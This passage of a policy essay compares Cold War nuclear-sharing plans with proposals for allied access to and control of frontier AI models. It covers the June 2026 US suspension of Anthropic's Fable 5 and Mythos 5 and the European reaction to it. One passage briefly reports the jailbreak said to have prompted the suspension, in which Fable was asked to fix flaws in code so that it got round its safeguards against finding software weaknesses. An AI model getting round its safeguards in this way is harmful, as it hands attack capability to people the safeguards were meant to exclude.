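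Under joint ownership with a veto, the members could split the key using a threshold scheme. Each of *n* members holds one share, and any *k* of them can rebuild the key, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. Any *n* − *k* + 1 members can block use by holding back their shares. With seven members and a threshold of five, three can block use. Raising the threshold to seven lets any one member block it, which is the unanimity rule Kennedy wanted for the missile fleet. To give the supplier an owner's veto, the designers would require its share every time the key is rebuilt.

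A threshold scheme controls only the unlocking of the weights. To keep anyone from copying the weights once they are running, the members also need protected chips and staff they all trust. A model answers requests all day, so the members would probably unlock it for a few weeks or months at a time, and a member would veto its use by refusing to renew.

An ally that has the weights in readable form can run the model without asking, adapt it to its own data and remove the developer's safeguards, and nobody can take the weights back. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) likewise note that developers who publish their weights cannot undo the release if someone later finds a danger. An ally's copy doesn't improve by itself, though, so the ally gradually falls behind if the developer keeps its next model private. The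 ally also still needs chips, which mostly come from American designers.

### An American project with allied partners

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the United States, allied governments and private companies to train frontier models. His main reason is cost. When he wrote, a frontier training run cost $10–100 million, and he expected $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend continued. The chip cluster needed for a run would typically cost about ten times as much as the run itself. He thinks these costs will leave only the largest technology companies, a single government, or the United States together with its allies able to build frontier models.

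Belfield ranks the three on seven qualities that a project to build advanced AI ought to have. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it.

Allies would share the cost and the debt, and would bring things the United States lacks. ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan are essential to making advanced chips, as are companies in South Korea and Japan. Britain and Canada have researchers, and France, Canada and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. Belfield thinks this gives the allies some leverage, because they could keep these resources for a joint project of their own. He considers that project a poor second choice, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American protection against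 China.

He also argues that the structure would give an adversary less to fear, because a president could hardly plan a surprise use of advanced AI in secret if several governments and companies had to know about the training runs. He adds that officials who have to explain themselves to partners would be less likely to take a reckless risk.

But the partners would probably have no vote. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each risks either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object or leave. He thinks the risk of their leaving would keep Washington's decisions close to what most of them wanted. That may be optimistic, because a partner that left would lose access to the model it had helped pay for, and the cluster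 would still be in the United States.

American agencies would also run the project's security. Belfield writes that American officials worry about another Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Allies might instead remember how that project treated Britain and Canada, which, Belfield notes, handed over research and scientists, had no part in the decisions and did not get the bomb afterwards.

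The project could give all members access to the model over a network from the United States, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and sell access at home. International inspectors would check that the licensees did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model, much as they monitor enriched uranium in power stations. A licensee would have more freedom than the host of a locked copy, but it would not own the model outright.

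If the pilot succeeded, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national frontier projects. Instead of banning them, Belfield proposes that chip makers sell their newest chips first, or eventually only, to the partnership. After training a model, the partnership would pass the chips on to licensed bodies in member states, so a government that kept its own programme would always be working with older chips. He concedes that this would reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one and concentrate power further.

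Zelikow and colleagues propose a smaller partnership, in which the allies would share work on threats rather than a model. It would grow out of the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models. The partners would study what hostile governments could do with the most advanced AI and how to defend against it. Membership would be limited because some of the work would involve building models trained to do harm. Even Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States and Britain, would not be admitted automatically.

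The essay compares this choice of members with the allies' arguments over nuclear sharing between 1942 and 1963, in which France and West Germany were the most important cases after Britain. It argues, however, that copying atomic arrangements that formally divide countries into haves and have-nots would be "premature and unwise", because the supposed haves have not yet worked out their own relations with the companies. The coalition it proposes would leave the weights with the developers and would not require any ally to stop building its own models.

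### Benefits in return for restraint

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Countries that accepted agreed to forgo military uses, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, monitored them. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a coalition on this model, led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities, and they would receive a share of the benefits of AI to compensate them for the burden.

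Zelikow and colleagues describe a similar exchange, which governments might enforce through export controls on chips, but they take no position on it. Belfield includes a harsher version among his four institutions. States without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips, so countries would be penalized for staying out as well as for cheating.

A member could receive money, new medicines, help with its electricity grid, or monitored use of a frontier model, all without the provider handing over weights. If the member gets use of a model, the provider can also restrict it. It can offer last year's model or a narrow medical one, limit the speed, filter the answers, and cut off access if the member breaks the agreement.

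Later writers on the idea distinguish between sharing benefits and sharing power. Money or monitored access makes an ally better off but hardly changes its position relative to the provider. Giving the ally the model's weights, or a say in decisions about the model, would strengthen that position. A government might adopt safety rules in return for benefits, but it would probably want some power before giving up its own AI programme.

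The provider's promise to share also has to be believable. The provider can withdraw network access in a minute, while a country that has closed its laboratories may need years to rebuild them. If advanced AI gave the provider an overwhelming lead, the provider could stop sharing and nobody would be able to punish it. One remedy is to move in stages, so that a country halts its programme but keeps its staff and chips until the benefits have arrived. That would be fairer, but it would also make it easier for the country to restart its programme.

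### A project without the United States

In this debate, a middle power is a country that has money, researchers and industry but cannot stay at the AI frontier alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls such countries "bridge powers" and proposes that they build frontier models together. It argues that a country that relies on American or Chinese models risks restrictions, data theft and bad terms of trade, while a country that avoids those models falls behind.

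Their economic argument is that countries can split the cost of training a model and each pay for their own use of it. Training costs the same whether one country or ten will use the model, while the cost of using it rises with the number of users. They project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster about $20.6 billion. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each.

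The partnership would start far behind the United States. By the blueprint's count, in October 2025 the United States had AI chips equivalent to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, while the other G7 members together had the equivalent of 79,000, less than a thirteenth as many. The blueprint suggests that the partnership could bet on new methods instead of matching American scale, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. It also calculates that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Many of the 87 may work for American companies, so the figure is a count of people the partnership could try to recruit.

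Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, also thinks middle powers should join forces to build frontier models, but he expects a much higher cost. According to a summary by Reed, who interviewed him, Leicht's estimate is about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The blueprint projects tens of billions for infrastructure, but it notes that its projections cover a single run and a single cluster, and that leading laboratories may carry out several such projects a year. Leicht's figure is probably closer to the cost of staying at the frontier, unless the bet on new methods succeeds.

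The founding members would decide whether to license the model, host it centrally or publish the weights. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for illustration, with each member's rights depending on how much money, computing power, data or staff it contributes. They want appointed managers to run the project under government oversight, because they fear that deciding by consensus would be slow.

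No American official could switch off a model that ran on chips the members already owned, but Washington could still delay the next model. The blueprint assumes that the partnership can keep buying American chips, and Brookings points out that American rules also cover some chip-making equipment that other countries produce with American technology.

*Capability club*, a paper published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes that the European Union start a club of middle powers, which could include Britain, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea. The paper gives its author's view, not the organisation's. It suggests that members do joint research on alternatives to the current way of building AI. It also suggests that other members could use the European gigafactories if they paid a reasonable contribution and opened their own computing facilities to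 Europeans.

The swap would create some mutual dependence, because a member that shut out the others could lose access to their chips. The article does not specify who would hold the weights of a joint model. It treats national initiatives, such as the one France and Germany announced in November 2025, as the foundation of the club, so members would have no reason to close them.

### Bargaining for access

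Leicht would prefer a closer partnership with the United States. In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, he said the goal should be to combine supply chains across the whole alliance, with the United States and the middle powers each doing what they are good at. A joint project of middle powers seems to be his second choice, or perhaps something for them to threaten.

Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers should compete at putting frontier AI to use. They say these countries can keep up with the superpowers, and even lead, by adapting the technology to their own governments and economies. This would mean importing models, and Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that countries that expect frontier AI to be available everywhere may find themselves scrambling for access at the last moment, on whatever terms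 they can get. In May 2026, a month before the American suspension, he predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access would soon be "scarce and selective".

Leicht therefore wants middle powers to have something to bargain with. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, he worries that a state-run American project might not share its models even with close allies. A middle power would need to contribute something that gives Washington a strong reason to provide access and keeps Washington from exploiting the ally's dependence. Chatham House similarly suggests that governments concentrate on one or two specialities, block foreign takeovers of the companies involved, and trade those capabilities for guaranteed long-term access.

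Allies could also bargain as a group. *The Future's Not Set*, a blog post by guywj, summarises Judith Dada's plan to combine Dutch chip-making machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. guywj warns that the United States might break up the group by making separate offers to its members. A joint project of middle powers could fail in the same way, guywj adds, so this danger is no reason to prefer either approach.

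The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks bargaining of this kind would leave Europe more dependent. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) attacks an essay in which, by her account, Leicht proposes that America build the models and Europe supply the factories. Under the promised terms, the data would stay in a local installation and Europe would get a share of the profits.

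Caffarra's first objection is a practical one, that there is no reason to trust that a company's information would stay local. To be useful in a factory, a model would need to take in the company's processes, trade secrets, prices, contracts and correspondence, and it would run on an American cloud company's computers. A hosted copy could technically keep the data inside the country, but the customer would have to be able to check the installation, and the supplier would have an obvious interest in limiting such checks.

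Her main objection is that after the deal, a factory that has built its operations around one model no longer has alternatives, so it has less bargaining power and gets less of the profit. She does not expect a contract to help, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. She cites the European companies that built businesses on search engines and app stores. They expected fair treatment because the platforms needed content, but millions of apps were competing for space in two stores.

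To illustrate her argument, suppose an American model is worth €10 million to a manufacturer over the life of a contract, and a free model with published weights is worth €8 million. Before the manufacturer commits itself, the American supplier can charge at most €2 million. If switching later would cost €5 million, the supplier can charge up to €7 million at renewal. The manufacturer can protect itself by keeping the switching cost low, for instance by making sure it can replace the model without rebuilding its systems.

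The dispute depends partly on how hard models are to replace. Several American companies sell similar ones, which should hold prices down, and a business can switch models more easily than it can move its customers to a different app store. A model that a supplier has adapted to ten years of factory records would be harder to replace. Caffarra is probably right about deep integration with a single supplier, but her argument applies less to a customer that buys from three.

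Competition between suppliers would not help if the American government told all of them to stop supplying. For that case, Caffarra relies on models with published weights, many of them Chinese, which she says have significantly narrowed the gap with the American frontier. A European company that holds such weights can keep using them whatever Washington does. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that this option will last. Some licences restrict use (Meta's Llama licence excludes most military applications), and governments may stop developers from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough.

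Leicht and Caffarra both think access without leverage is dangerous. Leicht expects a middle power to be able to keep its leverage while importing the models, but Caffarra expects importing them to take that leverage away. ECFR reports that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain, which gives some support to Caffarra's view.

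### Which proposals would replace allies' own programmes

The following entries compare the proposals on model weights, control, payment and national programmes. Those for O'Keefe and for Leicht's bargaining proposal are inferred from how each arrangement would have to work.

| Proposal | Who holds the weights | Who can switch the model off | Who pays | National programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
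| Belfield | The joint project in the United States, perhaps also licensed bodies in member states | The US government | Member governments and companies | Absorbed through control of chip sales |
| Zelikow and colleagues | The developers | The developers, or governments with authority over them | Governments, for the security work | Unaffected |
| O'Keefe | Developers in the providing states | The providers | The providers fund the benefits | Allowed, under safety rules |
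| Abecassis and colleagues | The members decide, with licensing as the working assumption | The members | The members, with access in proportion | Allowed |
| ECFR | Undecided | The member that hosts the chips | The members, in money or computing power | Linked together |
| Leicht, on bargaining | American developers | The developer or the US government | The customers | Allowed |

Only Belfield's partnership aims to leave allies without separate frontier programmes, mainly by controlling chips. Members would get a share in return, but a government disappointed with its share would still have trouble buying the chips to build its own model. O'Keefe's coalition aims to prevent dangerous development by its members. A member could keep a frontier programme if it followed the rules, though the rules might make some projects impossible.

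The Oxford blueprint and the ECFR club have the opposite aim, since both would add a frontier developer outside the United States and China. They might still lead some members to drop national efforts, because a government that helps pay for a shared model has less money and less reason to train its own. But those members would not have promised to forgo their own models, and could change their minds.

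Leicht's bargaining strategy does not ask allies to renounce anything. Still, reliable access might persuade a finance minister that a domestic model would be a waste of money. The United States would then have headed off a rival without sharing ownership. If access proved unreliable, the case for the Oxford plan would be stronger.

The plans also affect one another's chances. Belfield's argument for including allies depends partly on their ability to build a joint project, even a mediocre one, without the United States. If European and Asian governments put serious money into the Oxford plan, Washington would have more reason to offer them something like Belfield's partnership, and they could ask for a vote in it.

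## The June 2026 suspension of American models and allies' plans to build their own

For 18 days in June 2026, the American government barred foreigners, including allied governments, from using two of the leading AI models. The ban is the closest thing yet to a test of whether dependence on one supplier makes allies want their own models. It was a mild test, because both models were new, older ones stayed available, and American customers lost access too.

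### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public only that week. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable has safeguards against misuse, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards in Mythos, which it offers to far fewer customers.

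On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. He ordered the company to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order made no exception for allies and also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

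Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick did not explain his concern in the letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. By the company's account, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

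Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), an article on a trade news site, reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the alarm. Some officials were therefore probably sincerely worried, but this does not show how serious the flaw was.

The company had also been quarrelling with the administration. Earlier in the year it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a blacklist of suppliers, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Allied governments could see the order as a security measure or as part of this quarrel. Either interpretation would mean that Washington was not trying to pressure them.

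### Whether answering a question is an export

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. He applied the regulation to every foreigner in the world. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

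He also treated access to a model as an export, although users never receive the model's weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none.

Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a huge number of another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the export rules do not count showing a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June a Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

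A ruling against the department would not have fully protected allies, because Washington can also ask companies to restrict access to their models. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

### How access came back and what Commerce kept

Lutnick eased the order the same day, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. For the next four days, some American organisations had Mythos while allied governments apparently still did not. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), losing access to Mythos had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

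On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Allies have no control over whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, and a change in circumstances could mean almost anything.

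Lifting the order also left open whether access counts as an export, so Commerce could quickly send a similar letter to another company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a review would normally have included the State Department, which has to explain American decisions to allies.

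A second order could have fewer drawbacks for Washington. In June, American customers lost access too, but a developer that has since built a reliable way to identify its users' nationality could cut off only foreigners.

An ally that trained its own model would still have to consider American export law if it used American chips. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting out computing power. The rule does not ban American chips in allied countries, but a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can also fall under the rule if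 their owner starts serving such companies.

The rule is aimed at China, and a government that trains a model for its own use could easily comply. But it gives Washington some say over how an ally uses American chips after delivery.

### What the European Commission promised

In response to the June order, some European lawmakers said Washington had a "kill switch" and that the European Union needed its own AI. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, warned that Europe could become a "digital colony". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a working lunch with G7 leaders, who also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models.

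The Commission responded most fully on 7 July, in an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. It wrote that Europe must develop "sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities" or depend on systems "that others can suddenly switch off" (quoted in Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

Its concrete measures are more modest. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* (2026), the Commission promised:

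- a way for the EU to evaluate AI models, including their cyber abilities, in 2027;
- a blueprint by the end of 2026 for giving European organisations access to advanced models for cyber defence;
- a secure platform for testing such models, also by the end of 2026;
- guidance on AI-powered attacks, and faster repair of software flaws.

All of these would help Europeans use other people's models safely or defend against them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters that the plan would come with no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

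InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026), a Greek report on the plan, puts the funding at €200 million from two existing EU programmes until the current EU budget ends in 2027. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the leading training run of 2025 cost $0.5 billion, so the whole sum would have paid for less than half of a run that was already out of date. The Commission also intended much of the money for cybersecurity tools.

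For computing power, the European Commission (2026) pointed to its existing AI Factories, the planned gigafactories and an investment fund it had already announced. It also promised a "Grand Challenge" that would bring companies and researchers together to repair software flaws with AI.

The small sum does not show that the Commission was insincere. Sevenard and Cook think Europe has understood that it must build as well as regulate, but they doubt that it can build, because of expensive electricity, slow permits, a shortage of computing power and salaries too low to attract the best researchers. Their essay is a polemic, and its evidence does not fully support the blame it places on Europe's environmental politics. But if they are even partly right, Europeans could want a frontier model and still spend little on one in the first six months. Larger sums would more likely appear in the EU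 budget that starts in 2028.

### Asking for access at the same time

On the day it published the plan, the Commission was also negotiating for access to Mythos, according to *EU will Risiken fortschrittlicher KI-Tools angehen* (Hancock, 2026). Washington had switched off the model less than four weeks earlier.

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Two days before the summit, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described European allies as demanding access to American models while building their own defence AI. Anthropic had at first let only a few countries, including Britain, evaluate Mythos. Stanciuc expected the official agenda to barely mention the subject and the arguments to take place in the corridors. The article relies largely on reporting by Politico and, as a preview, does not cover what the leaders agreed.

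In late June, the EU also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Reiners (2026) reports that France dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. Copying them could have hurt the Dutch company ASML.

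Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was a guarantee that Europe would keep getting advanced American chips and models. He did not get one, but the EU still signed within weeks of the June order.

This is good evidence that European officials did not conclude from the shutdown that they should do without the United States. It is weaker evidence that they had given up on a European model, because they would need American chips to train one. Joining Pax Silica could help Europe either build its own model or keep using American ones, but Viola's request for models as well as chips suggests that the Commission expected to keep using American systems for years.

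Reiners also reports that by October the EU and Canada were looking to work together to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. This is closer to the joint projects that several writers had proposed, but exploring alternatives requires little commitment.

### European companies kept their suppliers

Companies had less reason than governments to care where a model came from. Most European businesses put performance and cost before independence, according to researchers and analysts in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written while both models were still suspended. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable".

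The article also cites deals that the French defence company Thales and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica made with Google in May. These show what companies wanted before the shutdown, not how they reacted to it. Google was selling them "sovereign" clouds, designed to give customers more control over their data, so these companies were already worried about dependence and chose an American supplier to reduce it.

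Other companies spread the risk across several suppliers. Siemens uses American and European models along with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Renault uses models from Google, Microsoft, DeepSeek and France's Mistral. If Washington cut off one or all of the American models, these companies could move some of their work to another supplier.

Spreading the risk does little to help a European model, though. Reiners thinks the Chinese models with published weights perform about as well as American ones and cost much less to run. A European company that lost its American supplier might therefore choose a Chinese model over one of Mistral's. Governments have more reason than companies to avoid Chinese models, at least for defence.

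There is some evidence of commercial demand for European AI. ASML had bought a stake in Mistral, and Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thinks a wish for independence was probably a major reason. He says companies care more about independence if they depend on trade secrets or work in industries caught up in geopolitics. ASML is unusual, since both the United States and China want what it makes.

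### How much of the demand is older than June

European governments had wanted more secure access to frontier models for months. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* reports that member states and EU institutions had been pressing the Commission for a strategy since Anthropic launched its first Mythos model in April, and that the export controls added urgency. The Commission published its plan 25 days after Lutnick's letter. That is little time to agree on nine measures with deadlines, so officials had probably drafted most of the plan already. The warning about systems that others can switch off may be a later addition.

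Plans for European models predate the order. The Franco-German initiative and the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues both date from 2025. On 11 June 2026, the day before the order, a group of AI researchers published *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe falls behind because it does not start building its own AI in time. Reiners traces part of Europe's wish for independence to American chip controls under Biden and Trump.

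Dependence on American models was therefore creating demand for alternatives before Washington suspended any models. The June order made the risk vivid and gave European politicians a good argument for reducing that dependence. Its best documented effect is on what they asked for, and they first asked for reliable access to American models. The July plan included little money for a European substitute, and the Commission had announced the larger facilities earlier.

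The 18-day shutdown was too short to show how allies would respond to a lasting loss of access. Governments could wait it out, and they could use Fable again by the time the Commission published its plan. If the controls had lasted a year, European companies would have had to replace the model, and ministers could have compared the cost of a European model with the cost of going without. An ally that expects a supplier to restore access soon has good reason to negotiate first, even if it would build its own model after a permanent cut-off.

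### Proposals to reassure allies

Reiners argues that Washington should simply guarantee its allies access to American AI. He thinks European fears of a kill switch are overblown, because officials reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak with the only tool they had. He adds that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could find ways that did not hurt some of America's most profitable companies.

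He may well be right about the motive. But an ally's hospitals or cyber defenders would lose a model just as completely whether the decision was hasty or hostile. The ally might find a hasty decision harder to prevent, because there would be no dispute to settle and no warning.

Reiners also argues that restrictions push customers towards competitors. The administration used the same reasoning in 2025, when it relaxed controls on the sale of Nvidia chips to China on the grounds that keeping them out would only hand the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. The argument applies more strongly to Europe, which Washington wants as a partner against China, but American officials have so far not applied it there. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, has called Europe's wish for technological independence backward and counterproductive, in Reiners's paraphrase.

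The "trusted partner" idea that the G7 leaders discussed would be a more limited form of reassurance. Washington would approve certain foreign organisations in advance, much as Lutnick approved American ones on 26 June. That would help the approved organisations, but Washington would still choose them. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objecting to this arrangement even for his own customers. He said that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

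A guarantee would change an ally's plans only if it restricted what the Commerce Department can do by letter. The department could write an exemption for allied countries into its regulations, promise several months' notice before withdrawing a model, or let allied governments keep running the version they already had while the two sides talked. Each would make it harder for Washington to act quickly against a real danger, such as a jailbreak that let anyone attack a power grid. American officials would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and Lutnick presumably considered the situation in June an emergency.

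## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the MLF and shared AI. Writers on AI have borrowed heavily from nuclear history, but mostly from other parts of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on subjects such as the discovery of fission, the Baruch Plan (a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy), arms races and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because no critic has yet addressed the MLF comparison, the objections to other nuclear analogies are the best available test of it.

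Hatz lists the main differences. AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment. Software is hard to detect, companies do much of the research, people disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and hard to predict. She replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is fair, but the comparison helps only if it identifies what each difference would change.

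In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She cites the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A comparison with the Multilateral Force is less likely to mislead in this way, since the force's supporters wanted to keep an ally from starting a nuclear programme, not to win a race. But it could wrongly suggest that allies want from AI what West Germany wanted from missiles.

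### A veto that users would notice

The fleet's missiles were a reserve that every government hoped never to fire. An American veto would not have affected West Germans day to day, and Bonn could have paid its 40 per cent share of the cost for decades without learning whether Washington would ever release a missile. Washington could therefore offer the allies what critics called an illusion of participation.

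An AI model answers requests all day, so a hospital or a cyber-defence team would notice a refusal within minutes. According to *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026), Anthropic first opened its Mythos 5 model to European organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, on 2 June 2026. The American order that cut them off came ten days later. A share in AI under an owner's veto would therefore be less reassuring than a share in the fleet, unless the owner almost never used the veto.

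Daily use could also help the supplier, however. No American president could prove in peacetime that he would risk Chicago to defend Hamburg. But a supplier that keeps a model running through elections and trade disputes adds to the evidence that it is reliable every day, and after several years an ally might reasonably trust it. The June order hurt Washington's credibility because it interrupted the service before Washington had built any record of reliability.

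### Income as well as standing

West Germany wanted equal standing and a firmer tie to the United States from the Multilateral Force. The fleet would have brought some contracts for European shipyards but no other obvious income, so finance ministries saw it as a cost. Allies want status and security from AI too, but they also want the money it could earn. A joint AI project would therefore have more to divide among its members, and there is a good precedent for such a project from the same years.

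In May 1961, the month of his Ottawa speech on a NATO missile fleet, Kennedy also told Congress that he wanted a global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements in 1964 that created Intelsat, an international organisation, to own and run the system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, the year after Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet, and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

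The allies accepted an American veto in Intelsat. Votes depended on telephone traffic, and the United States started with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American vote, so Washington had to persuade at least one European member. If the members could not agree on a contract, launch or budget within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply without any European vote. In return for their money, members got satellite service, a return on their capital, free access to the technical information and a chance to win contracts.

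Intelsat is probably the best evidence that allies will pay for a system they cannot control. They had little choice, because the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival but realised they lacked the technology. But they were also buying something they would use every day, and AI that is mostly commercial is more like that than like a missile fleet.

The Intelsat precedent has limits. Armed forces set up their own satellite systems, so Intelsat did not have to decide who could use it in a war. Governments could not separate the uses of a model like Mythos so easily, because the same skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Intelsat also only delayed its rivals. The interim agreements ruled out regional systems, but new agreements in 1973 allowed them and capped the American vote at 40 per cent. By the 1980s Intelsat was competing with a European system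 and others.

Allies may want a share in AI more than they wanted the fleet, partly because they have less reason to be confident in Washington. Bundy told Kennedy in June 1963 that Europeans were reluctant to pay for the fleet partly because of their "serene confidence" in American superiority and in Washington's will to use it for them. He thought this was good news, and it probably was, but it left the fleet with little enthusiastic support. In 2026, by contrast, allies lost access to two American models without warning.

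### Warheads can be taken back

American custodians could have counted the warheads on each ship, and the United States could have removed them if the alliance broke up. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may not know that anyone has taken it. Mixed manning would do little to prevent this, because one engineer with access to readable weights could copy them.

Washington therefore has more reason to be strict with model weights than it had with warheads. In 1963 Merchant's team was ready to give up sole custody of the warheads because the unanimity rule would still have let Washington block a launch. No voting rule could stop an ally from using weights it had already copied. The United States would probably offer a locked copy or access over a network, and either would preserve the owner's veto.

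Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, tries to get round this by splitting the encrypted weights among nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut the centres down.

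The fleet's designers wanted to stop the Germans from seizing a ship, whereas Forethought's rules are meant mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has succeeded. The rules seem sensible for that purpose, but they would give Germany a much smaller stake than the fleet would have. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them, an average of under 2 per cent each.

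The comparison with the fleet can apply only to models that someone still controls, because no custody arrangement would work on a model whose developer had published its weights. Gibbons quotes two other writers who say, correctly, that nuclear history has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

### Companies own the models

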